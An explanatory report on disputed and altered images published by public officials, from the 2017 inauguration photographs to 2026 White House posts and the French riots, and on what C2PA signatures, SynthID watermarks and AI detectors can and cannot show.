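# Altered and disputed images from public officials, and what provenance systems can do about them

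## Why official images are disputed and how images can be checked

An official image is a photograph or recording that a government body or official publishes as a record of an event. Defence ministries post aerial footage of strikes, police forces release video of arrests, and press offices hand out photographs of ceremonies. Journalists, courts and voters treat these images as evidence, often because they have no others. Disputes begin when an outsider has reason to think an image was altered, mislabelled or incomplete, or when an official makes the same charge against someone else's image. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) observed in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, that realistic fakes are also becoming easier to produce and harder to recognise. Companies and legislators have responded by promoting signed records of a file's origin that travel with it.

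Three kinds of conduct by officials lead to these disputes. First, an official may publish an image that somebody has altered or fabricated. To expose an altered image, a critic needs the unaltered version or some trace of the change, and must then show that the change matters, since cropping and relighting are routine. Second, an official may deny that a genuine image is real, usually when the image is damaging, and whoever holds it then has to persuade people that it is genuine. Third, an official may release only an excerpt or a processed copy of footage when the agency holds the only recording, so nobody outside the agency can find out whether anything is wrong with what was released.

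### Two cases from 2017

On 20 January 2017 a Reuters photographer took a picture of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration from the top of the Washington Monument, the same vantage point as a picture of Barack Obama's in 2009. Reuters published the two side by side that afternoon, as Dotan and Phillips recount in *the Dangerous Rise of "alternative" Facts*, and the 2017 crowd was plainly smaller. Lemire and Colvin's *Fact check* ran a similar pair from the Associated Press, also taken from the top of the monument shortly before noon. Trump said the field had looked to him like "a million, million and a half people". His press secretary, Sean Spicer, told reporters that this was the largest audience ever to witness an inauguration and that news photographs had been framed to make the crowd look small. The government had no count of its own because the National Park Service had stopped counting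 crowds after a similar dispute over the Million Man March of 1995, as Michigan Public's *The surprising reason why the Park Service won't count folks* (2025) explains.

Trump also telephoned the acting director of the Park Service, Michael Reynolds, on 21 January and asked for photographs. After a complaint, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General investigated the service's response. Its *Investigative Report of Questionable Actions Allegedly Taken by NPS Officials* (2017) confirmed the call, counted six pictures sent to the White House and found the response appropriate. The investigators wrote that an employee had used his "professional judgment" to select views of the area where most of the crowd stood.

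The Guardian later obtained interview records under freedom of information law that gave more detail. According to Global News, communications officials had asked a photographer to edit a few more pictures for a second submission, and he cropped out the sky and the bottom of the frame, "where the crowd ended", though nobody had told him to crop. One official had the impression that Trump wanted the crowd to look fuller, and another had drawn a similar conclusion from a call by Spicer. It is unclear whether anyone used the cropped versions. The inspector general's public report did not disclose the cropping, as The Hill's *Photographer cropped inauguration photos to make crowd look larger after Trump intervention* showed by comparing the two accounts. The affair therefore involved both a public attack on genuine photographs and the private preparation of altered ones.

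The Russian case was cruder. On 14 November 2017 the Ministry of Defence posted images on Twitter and Facebook, in Russian, Arabic and English, as "irrefutable evidence" that US forces were protecting Islamic State fighters. One supposedly showed a convoy leaving the Syrian town of Abu Kamal five days earlier. Twitter users quickly recognised the image, and Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Defence Publishes Screenshots of Computer Games* (2017) confirmed with a side-by-side comparison that it was a frame from a promotional video for a mobile phone game, *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*. The crop had removed the game's controls but left a few letters of the developer's disclaimer in the corner. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a fact-checking group, traced the remaining images to a June 2016 video of the Iraqi air force bombing Islamic State in Iraq.

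The ministry took the posts down and blamed a civilian employee for attaching the wrong pictures. Within hours, it issued different images and repeated the accusation, according to the BBC's *Russia posts video game screenshot as 'proof' of US helping IS*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "mistakes happen" and that the employee had been punished, The Moscow Times (2017) reported. Outsiders could not test the ministry's explanation, but they did not need to, because the game's video was public.

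### What sets officials apart

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) list the difficulty of identifying the maker of a fake among the first obstacles to suing them. The metadata (information stored in a file about the file, such as its date or device) may not identify anyone, and a careful distributor stays anonymous. With official images, everybody knows who published them, and the publisher's name is much of the reason people believe them. It also helps the images reach more people. Russian state media broadcast the ministry's images on the day they appeared, The Moscow Times reported, and Spicer could make his case from the White House briefing room.

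Who holds the original matters at least as much. Chesney and Citron open with a fake from 2018. Someone had altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it. Chesney and Citron argue that the damage would have been worse if the genuine picture had not already been in wide circulation, if journalists had not been paying attention, and if the fake had been better made. An agency whose own camera made the only recording can prevent a quick check against the original, because it decides which part to release, in what form and when.

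The agency that supplies an image is often also a party to the dispute. The ministry that vouched for the convoy was fighting in Syria and accusing a rival there. The Park Service photographs came from an agency whose acting director had just received a call from the president. Neither fact proves bad faith, but in each case the people best placed to supply a picture had a reason to want it to look a certain way. An official who vouches for a picture may not know where it came from, either. Vladimir Putin once showed the film director Oliver Stone footage that he described as Russian forces in Syria. It was old footage of US forces in Afghanistan. According to Bellingcat, the Kremlin said the Ministry of Defence had provided it.

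### The liar's dividend

Officials can also dismiss a damaging but genuine image as fake. Chesney and Citron call the benefit of dismissing true evidence this way, when people know that convincing fakes exist, the liar's dividend. They argue that it comes from public awareness of deepfakes, a word they use for realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio in general. People who learn that any recording might be false do not learn from this how to tell which ones are, so they doubt authentic recordings as readily as forged ones. Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can then appeal to that doubt. The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes.

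Chesney and Citron expected people in authority to gain most. They argued that if the public comes to see truth as a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent. They also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces an altered recording that seems to contradict the accusation. This is more likely to succeed where nobody else has the technical capacity to expose the fraud, which favors a well-resourced agency over a private citizen.

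The two scholars were making a forecast, based on research about confirmation bias and on falling trust in news. Others have since run experiments to test whether such denials benefit the people who make them. The inauguration dispute also suggests that the tactic is older than the technology. Spicer alleged misleading framing rather than fabrication, and relied on people already knowing that camera angles can deceive.

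### Three questions and four ways of checking

Arguments about an image tend to confuse three questions, which are who issued the file, whether it has been changed, and whether the event it shows happened. Answering one can leave the others unanswered. Nobody doubted who issued the convoy picture, since the ministry had posted it on its own accounts, but the picture was false because there had been no such convoy. The inauguration pictures had been changed by cropping. Everyone in them had really stood on the Mall, but the crops misleadingly made the crowd seem to continue past the edge of the frame.

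Comparing an image with other recordings is the most direct way to check whether the event happened. An investigator gathers pictures from other cameras, works out where and when each was taken, and checks whether they agree. Trump's supporters objected that Reuters had taken its 2017 picture earlier in the ceremony than its 2009 one, while security delays were still keeping people out. Dotan and Phillips reply that the times were similar and that pictures from several other positions, along with time-lapse video of the entire event, support Reuters. Comparison can also reveal where an image was used before, as it did with the game. Software can help find matches by using fingerprints, short codes computed from a picture's content that survive minor edits, although Young and colleagues advise that a person review possible matches. Comparison helps little when only one camera was running.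 Genuine pictures can also seem to conflict. A CNN panorama from another vantage point showed a crowd much like the one in the photographs Spicer had chosen.

Provenance records describe a file's history, including who or what made it, when, with which tools, and what edits followed. Ordinary metadata may contain some of this, but anyone can rewrite it. The main secure alternative comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose records are known publicly as Content Credentials. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partner agencies describe these as cryptographically signed metadata. The digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly this data, and the checking tool compares the signer with a trust list, as C2PA explains. These checks can show who issued a file and whether it has changed,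 but not whether it depicts an event accurately. The guiding principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials* exclude any verdict on whether provenance data are "good" or "bad", and Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". If the Russian ministry had signed its picture after cropping it, the signature would have passed the check. Dotan and Phillips, writing for the Starling Lab, which builds such systems, argue that sealed records would have made the Park Service's edits visible to everyone. That is plausible if the service had signed the originals and published the edit history with the crops, but judging the size of the crowd would still have required images from other cameras.

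An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in an image's pixels or in sound. An encoder adds it by slightly changing the content, and a decoder later detects it, often recovering a reference number that leads to a fuller provenance record. This can help recover a record that someone has stripped from the file. Detecting a watermark indicates only that a tool that adds this mark made or processed the file. Because the mark can survive edits, it cannot by itself establish that the file is an exact copy of the one that was marked. Watermarks can also be removed, and Young and colleagues cite methods that do so almost perfectly with little loss of quality. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't establish where a file came from, since the source may be a camera, an AI system that adds no mark, or someone who removed the mark.

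AI detectors estimate from a file's appearance whether AI produced it, so they need no cooperation from its maker. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own tools are probably about 95 per cent accurate on files from known generators that nobody has altered to fool the detector, though they call this figure speculative. They cite precision below 70 per cent for off-the-shelf tools on difficult test sets, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30 per cent. Even 95 per cent accuracy is a poor basis for settling a public dispute. If errors fell evenly on real and synthetic files, a detector would label about 50 of every 1,000 genuine photographs as AI-made, and anyone who wanted to deny one of those pictures could cite the result. A correct reading would not have exposed the Park Service's crops or the old Iraqi footage either, because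 neither involved AI. Young and colleagues conclude that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against a false claim of fakery. They may be right about events with a single recording, provided people trust the signer. But the best defence of the Reuters photograph of the Mall in 2017 was that many other people had photographed the scene too.

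## The altered arrest photograph posted by the White House

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest, about half an hour after a cabinet member had posted the original. Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, had helped lead a demonstration the previous Sunday during a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official serves as a pastor. Protests had spread through Minneapolis and St Paul since an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good earlier that month. Critics could prove the alteration within hours because the original was already public, but they had much more trouble finding out how the altered version was made.

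### The two pictures

Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted the first picture on X that morning. It shows Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression as an agent leads her away. In the version on the White House's official account, she is weeping. The Guardian observed that her skin also looks darker, PetaPixel reports in *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026). The caption, in capitals, read "Arrested far-left agitator Nekima Levy Armstrong for orchestrating church riots in Minnesota" (Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*). The post did not disclose any change. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version (CBS News, *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*). By the afternoon it had about 2.5 million views (Daily Herald, *White House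 shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*).

Users of X attached a Community Note, a correction that the platform shows beneath a post when enough contributors rate the note helpful. The note described the image as "digitally altered" and pointed out that the White House had added no disclaimer. It is unclear how many of that day's viewers saw the post with the note.

Officials did not deny the change. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote on X to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes": "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent a link to that message. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, posted a parody of someone asking the same question. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* treats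 the response as an admission. That seems fair, since neither official defended the picture as accurate. They also did not explain who had changed it or with what software.

Levy Armstrong responded by releasing a video of the arrest, filmed by her husband, Marques Armstrong, on Friday, the day she left custody. It runs for more than seven minutes and shows agents handcuffing her and leading her into a government vehicle. Brook and Raza, reporting for the Associated Press, found no point at which she appeared to cry. In the video she asks why one of the agents is recording her on a phone. "It's not going to be on Twitter," the agent replies, adding, "We don't want to create a false narrative." It is unclear whether Noem's photograph came from that agent or from somebody else.

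### Proof by comparison

NOTUS called the altered picture highly realistic and observed that the change was apparent only next to the other version. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, overlaid the two images and concluded that someone had manipulated the White House's copy.

An overlay works because people and the camera move, so even pictures taken a fraction of a second apart differ slightly across the whole frame. If two images coincide everywhere except in one woman's face, they come from the same exposure and somebody has edited at least one of them. The overlay alone does not show which is the original, but the order of publication helps. For *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, The Intercept used several image search engines and found the calm version first in a pair of posts by Noem, and the weeping version first on the White House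 account. Jordan Kushner, a lawyer for Levy Armstrong who was at the arrest, described her as "calm, rational, and dignified". He was not neutral, but the video supports his description and the White House offered nothing to contradict it.

This proof depended on Noem having posted her picture first. Without it, the best evidence would have been the husband's video, which shows only that Levy Armstrong did not cry during those seven minutes. An official could have answered that the photograph showed a later moment, when no one on her side was filming. The agency would then have held the only recording that could settle the matter.

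Comparing the images showed that the face had changed, but not how. Farid told CBS News that the editor had probably used AI, while the Daily Herald considered conventional editing software just as possible. A hidden watermark seemed to indicate which method had been used.

### Google's contradictory results

The Intercept ran the weeping image through a tool that checks for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The tool flagged the image as manipulated with Google's AI. The Intercept published this finding on 22 January, and Google at first declined to comment.

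Google then asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results. In one, the same tool reported that the crying image was authentic. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept, "We're trying to understand the discrepancy", but did not answer repeated questions about it. On 24 January The Intercept revised the article and its headline to reflect the conflicting results.

The first result may have been a false alarm, or the mark may have been there and a later test missed it, perhaps because someone had submitted a copy that a website had compressed or resized. The software that turns the detector's reading into a sentence may also have garbled it. Google gave The Intercept no explanation, so there is no good basis for choosing among these possibilities. The White House may have used a Google tool, but it may equally have used another company's program or no AI at all.

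The word "authentic" was wrong on any of these accounts, since somebody could have painted in the tears by hand and left no watermark. Even if correct, the first result only linked the file to a Google product and did not show which part of the picture had changed.

The contradiction mattered little because the overlay had already settled whether the image was altered. If the watermark had been the only evidence, the White House could have cited the second result as Google's confirmation that the picture was genuine, and critics could only have pointed to the first. A journalist who has only one such reading is therefore in a weak position against a determined official, and should look for the original image before publishing a conclusion about the tool.

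### The meme defence

By January 2026 the administration had a long record of posting AI-generated images. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, called it the first White House to embrace such imagery in everyday communication, and described videos in which Trump wears a crown or drops excrement on protesters from a jet. Poynter, a journalism institute, counted at least 14 posts using AI on the official White House account by October 2025, according to PetaPixel. Two days before the arrest picture, Trump had posted an AI image of himself holding an American flag in Greenland. Dorr's reply grouped the weeping photograph with these posts, and a White House spokesperson told NOTUS by email that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message".

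Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, gave a fuller defence to Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*. People who spend their lives online, he said, "will see it and instantly recognize it as a meme". Older relatives may not understand it, but because it looks real they will ask their children or grandchildren about it. In his account, a fierce reaction from outsiders is also welcome because it helps the picture spread. On this view, the tears are a kind of caricature aimed at an audience that knows the account's habits.

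Henry expects some viewers to be unable to tell that the picture was altered, and he counts their confusion as part of how it works. A caricature, by contrast, does not need anyone to mistake it for a photograph. Farid made the same distinction. He considered the jet video "tasteless and disturbing" but not designed to deceive, whereas the arrest picture was manipulated and carried no label. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought the subtlety of the alteration made it worse, because the picture was completely plausible and demeaned the person under arrest. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, thought calling it a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke to escape criticism for posting manipulated media.

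The caption is also difficult to reconcile with the defence. It announced a real arrest, gave the woman's real name and accused her of a crime. A reader who took the post as news would have had the facts right except for her face and her guilt, which no court had decided. The White House itself relied on the distinction between jokes and evidence. In the same email to NOTUS, the spokesperson insisted that pictures of detainees that Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered". Readers therefore had to treat some official pictures as fact and others as jokes, without a label to tell them apart. Farid expected them to stop trying to tell the difference, and asked why anyone should now believe the administration's images of Venezuelan drug boats.

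Neither side had measured how many viewers believed the picture. The 2.5 million views include those of people who recognised it as altered, came to mock it or scrolled past. But the case against the defence doesn't depend on many people having been fooled, because a few jurors who believed the picture could be enough to harm Levy Armstrong.

Her lawyer, Kushner, told CBS News the same day that the fictitious picture was prejudicing the potential jury pool. Reports differed on the charge she would face. Noem cited a statute against conspiring to violate people's constitutional rights, while The Intercept named the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, a 1994 law that Congress passed mainly to protect abortion clinics. Two defence lawyers not involved in the case disagreed about how much the picture would matter. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that some people might read weakness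 and fear as guilt, and that he would try to use the image as evidence that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby said he would try to prevent a repetition but did not expect a dismissal or "any meaningful sanction from a judge". Lichtman's plan would require a court to infer the prosecutors' motives from a post by the White House communications staff.

Huamani describes the arrest picture as part of a flood of AI-edited imagery that people across the political spectrum shared after federal officers killed Good and, later in January, Alex Pretti. Fabricated videos showed women driving away from ICE officers, or people shouting at officers and throwing food at them. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos for a living, thought most came from accounts seeking clicks and that some of ICE's opponents watched them as "fan fiction". The White House has far more authority than these accounts, and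 Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, feared that its example would give other people in power permission to share unlabelled synthetic pictures.

### The picture with Xi Jinping

Eight months later, on 23 September 2026, President Trump welcomed the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. The next day he posted an altered image of the ceremony on his social network, Truth Social. It shows the two men on the tarmac, with Trump standing upright and saluting as a military aircraft passes overhead.

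Press photographs of the flyover are less dignified and show Trump grimacing as a B-1 bomber passes over, according to *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026), a comparison in the Danish newspaper B.T. Trump wore gloves at the ceremony, but Madsen found that one seems to be missing from the posted picture. The aircraft, Xi's features and parts of the background also differ. Footage shows that the leaders' wives, Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan, were with them, but neither appears in the image. Their absence is weaker evidence than the salute because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*, someone may have cropped them out or other people may be blocking them from view.

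Accounts differ most over the identity of a woman behind Trump. The Jerusalem Post identified her in its headline as Natalie Harp, an aide who is almost always with the president. gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), which summarises a report by PetaPixel, describes the image as replacing an official with Harp. But Madsen reports that the woman is Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, with a changed face and different clothes. Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Sharing Photo With MAGA Official's Face Seemingly Edited* (2026), from an entertainment site, gives the same account and adds that there is no evidence Harp attended. Crowley did attend and posted her own photographs of the event.

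The second reading is more likely, and it leaves open whether anyone meant to put Harp in the picture. Generative tools often redraw an entire image when a user asks for one change, and small faces in the background are distorted most. A request to replace a grimace with a salute could also have altered Crowley's face, removed a glove and reshaped the aircraft. This is conjecture, but it would explain why there are so many pointless differences. Whatever the cause, the altered picture led a newspaper to report that the wrong woman was there.

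Journalists reached firmer conclusions about the method as the days passed. On 25 September, IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Weird' AI-Style Photo Edits Out Melania* (2026) cautioned that no forensic analysis had established how the image was changed. A day later, ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) reported that experts assumed AI was at work. On 28 September, Artuch's *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (2026) reported that the fact-checking desk of Spain's public broadcaster had concluded the image was "manipulada con inteligencia artificial". The gen-ai.news summary mentions inconsistent lighting, skin tone and edges around the woman, which suggest either compositing or generation. Madsen noted that nobody knew who had made the changes before Trump posted the picture, and The Jerusalem Post had no comment from Trump or the White House.

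### The White House column, and OpenAI's use of SynthID

In October Trump posted pictures of restoration work at the White House, including a column before and after repair. The site gen-ai.news (2026) summarises The Verge's account in *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work*. Reddit users had counted the steps on each side of the restored column and found that the two numbers differed from each other and from the number in the "before" picture. The camera angle and fine details also matched more closely than would be expected in photographs taken weeks apart. Google's detection tool then labelled the "after" picture "made or edited with OpenAI". *Trump se chlubil restaurátorskou prací na Bílém domě, nejvíce odpracovala umělá inteligence* (Vlasák, 2026) likewise concluded that AI had apparently done much of the work.

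This evidence is stronger than the January watermark result because the steps and the label independently support the same conclusion, but it does not establish whether workers had repaired the column. Somebody may have fabricated the repair from the "before" picture, or used AI to tidy a genuine photograph of finished work. A new photograph from the same spot would settle the question, if the White House let an independent photographer take one.

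A Google tool naming OpenAI also reflects a change in who used SynthID during the year. In January The Intercept described SynthID as a marker that Google's own AI tools used. In *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, Novak (2026) examined pictures that supposedly showed Trump kissing Harp on a golf course and found that images from OpenAI's tools also carried the marker by 1 December. The label on the column suggests that OpenAI had adopted it by mid-October, unless Google's tool was reading some other data in the file. The wider coverage makes a positive result more likely when someone has used a popular image generator, but a negative result is still weak evidence that no AI was used.

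Novak compared this kind of evidence with ordinary AI detectors. ZeroGPT, which ranks high in Google searches, rated one of the golf course pictures "93% real", and a second detector also classified it as real with high confidence. SynthID's checker found the watermark in both a blurred and a sharper version, and the mark survived editing in Photoshop. An earlier set of fake kissing pictures had spread in September. In *REVEALED*, Nover and Waldvogel (2026) checked those for The Washington Post with tools from both OpenAI and Google, searched for earlier copies and noted distorted hands. The White House correctly called those pictures fake.

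Yet Novak warned against treating the watermark as proof that an image is fake. Over Thanksgiving weekend Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph that many people denounced as fake because it contained a SynthID watermark. Khanna said he had used AI to obscure some family photographs visible in the shot, but many of his critics remained unconvinced. If his explanation is true, the watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the file, and his critics were wrong to conclude that the scene was fake. Novak judged the golf course pictures fake partly because no reliable source offered other evidence that the event had happened.

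### What a signed edit history would have added

A signed edit history in Content Credentials could have named the program used on the arrest photograph and recorded an edit, resolving the question that SynthID left open. But that history would exist only if the White House had used software that writes one and had left it in the file. Staff who published the picture without a disclaimer had no obvious reason to do either. Viewers would also have needed X to display the record. Carrasco, who regards the C2PA system as a step toward a solution, told Huamani in January that he did not expect wide adoption for at least another year.

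A cryptographic signature on the unaltered photograph would have been more useful if Noem had never posted it. If her department's camera had signed the picture at capture and Levy Armstrong's lawyers had later obtained the file, they could have shown a court that nobody had changed it since. The government would have had trouble disowning a signature from its own equipment. Noem's public post served the same purpose without a signature.

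Signed originals would have helped even less in the Xi case, because several news organisations had photographed the ceremony and nobody accused them of forgery. It was unclear who had edited Trump's copy, which photograph they had started from, and whether the change to Crowley's face was deliberate. A complete history of the copy could have established the first two and shown that the woman in the source photograph was Crowley, but not whether the editor meant to change her face.

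A provenance record would have helped most with the column, because the public had no independent "after" photograph. A record that began with a new camera exposure would have supported the claim that the work was finished, while one that began with the "before" picture and then listed an image generator would have shown that the comparison was fabricated.

Officials sometimes leave revealing metadata in their images. In June, the White House and Trump posted a picture of a golden eagle on the Truman Balcony as a gift for the nation's 250th birthday. *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the image's metadata showed it was AI-generated. The White House had little reason to forge metadata that labelled its own picture as synthetic. Journalists can use such carelessness but cannot count on it.

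Khanna had the opposite incentive because he wanted people to know exactly what he had changed, but the watermark could show only that he had used AI. A signed history that preserved the original and marked the obscured areas would have supported his account, but publishing the original would have revealed the family photographs he was trying to hide.

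## Officials who call footage fake in the United States, France and Iran

Khanna's critics rejected a photograph because it contained a real trace of AI, but the scene it showed may well have been genuine. Presidents and courts make similar accusations, usually with better access to the facts and a far larger audience. In September 2025 Donald Trump called a video fake when it was almost certainly real. In October 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that AI images showed riot scenes that had never happened. He did not identify any of the images, though fact-checkers had found several. In Iran, government supporters and sometimes officials pointed to AI traces in altered copies of pictures of real events.

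### The White House window

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, an Instagram account called washingtonianprobs posted a video of the White House. A person in white trousers puts a foot out onto a second-floor windowsill and drops what looks like a black plastic bag. Later, someone tosses out something long and white. Because the president's private residence is on that floor, viewers joked about security and speculated about what was in the bag. A White House official told TIME, "It was a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Trump had spent Sunday and Monday at his golf club in Virginia. Two sources had also indicated over the weekend that the video was real and related to renovation work in the room (Cancryn, 2025, *Trump calls video of bag being thrown from White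 House an ‘AI-generated’*).

On Tuesday 2 September, hours after the official's statement, a reporter asked Trump about the video in the Oval Office. He said it was probably AI-generated, because the windows were sealed and bulletproof and weighed about 600 pounds each. He then watched it on Fox News reporter Peter Doocy's phone and repeated his answer. According to the Associated Press (AP) report carried by Newsday (2025), he also said of the technology's drawbacks, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The White House did not respond when the AP asked why the president and his staff disagreed.

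The remark is close to a definition of the liar's dividend, and Trump is well placed to benefit from it. He seems to have meant it as a joke, and it does not prove that he was lying about the window. He may not have known what his staff had told reporters, but unlike most people who doubt a video, he had the means to find out before answering.

Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who later compared the two arrest photographs, examined the video the same day and found no evidence that it was generated or manipulated. He detected no watermark. The shadows were physically consistent, including the one cast by the falling bag. The building looked right, including the American and POW/MIA flags flying above it, and the flags moved without the flaws common in AI video. Inal, Looft and colleagues (2025), in *Trump calls video of bag thrown out of White House fake*, also report that the video was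 longer than the eight to ten seconds that video generators could typically produce at the time. Farid gave its length only some weight as evidence against AI generation, because a forger can generate a second clip from the last frame of the first and join them.

Nearly all of this is evidence that Farid looked for defects and found none. A good enough forgery would pass the same inspection, and the argument from length weakens as generators improve. Inal and colleagues noted that their own network, ABC News, had not independently verified the video. The case against the president's denial rested largely on his own staff. The White House official's statement is better evidence than Farid's inspection because the official had no obvious reason to vouch for an embarrassing fake. Black Dot Research's *Is this video of black bags being thrown out* (2025) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes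 also confirmed the footage and cited a White House spokesperson's account of routine maintenance.

Trump's argument about the windows could at least be tested. Michelle Obama complained on television in 2015 that "the windows in our house don't open", which suggests that Trump was describing the residence as its occupants know it. However, a contractor may be able to open windows that the first family cannot open for fresh air.

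Trump had made a more serious accusation of this kind during the 2024 campaign. On 11 August he claimed on Truth Social that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to invent the crowd that met her aircraft at Detroit's main airport four days earlier. As proof he pointed to the polished side of the plane, which seemed to reflect nobody. Thousands of people had attended, and news organisations had photographed, filmed and broadcast the rally from many positions, so the evidence against him was public before he posted. Spicer's complaint about the inauguration photographs had also concerned a crowd recorded by many cameras.

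No other camera's footage supported the window video. If neither the White House nor CNN's sources had spoken to the press, the only evidence for the video would have been Farid's failure to find a flaw in it. The denial lasted a few hours, and at most it could have hidden a bag of building waste.

### Macron and the riots of 17 October

The French case involved real violence and many fabricated pictures of it. Protests over living costs and conditions in schools turned into riots and looting in Paris and other cities on the weekend of 17 October 2026. Trump claimed, without evidence, that Muslim migrants were responsible, and urged Macron to close France's borders. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also linked the unrest to immigration and Islamism.

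Macron replied on 21 October, while travelling in Qatar. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said. He added that leaders in the middle of election campaigns "sometimes naively repeat AI-generated content". When a reporter asked if he meant Trump, he answered, "Among others." ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that he did not specify the images or explain how he knew they were false. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026), he saw no direct foreign interference in the riots but objected to how others portrayed them.

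Macron gave no examples of the scenes he said never happened, but news reports describe several images that fit. Two days before he spoke, Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, reported that a girl shown with a placard full of spelling mistakes never marched, and that AI had produced a picture of the Pink Panther in front of a riot police truck. Accounts with many followers were mixing such images with real photographs, and elected politicians and a police union shared them without checking. Enikos' *Γαλλία* (2026) listed another, of Palestinian flags under the Eiffel Tower. The day after Macron spoke, Turcev (2026), in *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu a été créée par intelligence*, reported that an aerial view of Paris in flames was also made by AI.

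Some of the false material did not involve AI. Zaki (2026), in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France*, found that people had passed off footage from Albania as French. A test for AI would not have flagged this footage. Zaki also named the television channel CNews as the main outlet relaying false stories about the protests.

The pictures of an elderly couple show how a fabricated image can attach itself to a claim that nobody has settled. During a broadcast on 17 October, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice commentator for the channel BFMTV, said a police source had told him of an attack on a couple aged about 80 near the Place de la République in Paris. Pictures supposedly showing the victims, half undressed, then spread online. One post had more than 3 million views by 19 October. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest*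 (2026) summarises what several newsrooms found:

- TF1 Info and the Spanish site Newtral ran copies through OpenAI's verification tool, which detected signs that AI had made them.
- EFE Verifica, the fact-checking desk of a Spanish news agency, found a SynthID watermark in one picture.
- France 24's Observers team traced one to a montage that the website Infos-Israel.news had published with an AI label, which later posts dropped.

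The last finding is the most useful because it identifies an earlier copy that its publisher had not presented as a photograph. Far-right accounts had since paired the pictures with unsupported claims about the couple's religion and the identity of the attackers. On 19 October the Paris prosecutor's office told TF1 Info that it had no information supporting the alleged assault. Neither this statement nor the watermarks rule out an assault. Rizet's source may have been wrong, or may have described an attack that the victims never reported.

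The violence that Macron did not dispute is well documented. Popular AI cites Reuters on clashes, fires and the police response, and Le Monde on livestreamed looting. Footage of people throwing stones at police vehicles drew millions of views. On 19 October the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, responded to the violence by saying that prefects, the state's local representatives, would choose areas for partial curfews.

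Macron's statement about the images was therefore true, but it gave people almost no help in deciding what to believe. A post of a video from Marseille had 47.8 million views, and viewers could not tell from his statement whether the video was one of the false scenes. Someone who disliked what it showed could cite the president to dismiss it, and Macron could reply that he had never mentioned it. Journalists could not refute him because he had named nothing for them to check, an omission the Associated Press noted the same day.

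In Macron's defense, he was answering questions abroad, he did not deny that there had been riots, and naming a fake can bring it new viewers. Popular AI concedes that his vagueness does not prove he was dismissing real footage. But the worry about publicity matters little for an image that millions of people have already seen and several newsrooms have debunked. Popular AI proposes that officials name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and issue a correction if they are wrong. Fact-checkers had already done the first two for the image of the elderly couple, so the president's office needed only to cite them.

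When Macron complained about the images, he also rejected claims that "hordes of migrants and Islamists" had invaded France. Those claims need a separate answer, because Trump's accusation would be just as unsupported if every picture of the riots were genuine. Footage of a burning car seldom shows who set fire to it or why.

### Altered copies of genuine scenes in Iran

Mahsa Alimardani works on visual evidence at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video. In The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran*, she says that the protests in Iran and the violent crackdown were real, but that the photographs and videos that reached the outside world drew so many accusations of AI manipulation that people could doubt even the authentic ones. She mentions similar problems in Turkey and Nepal in 2025 and considers Iran perhaps the worst case.

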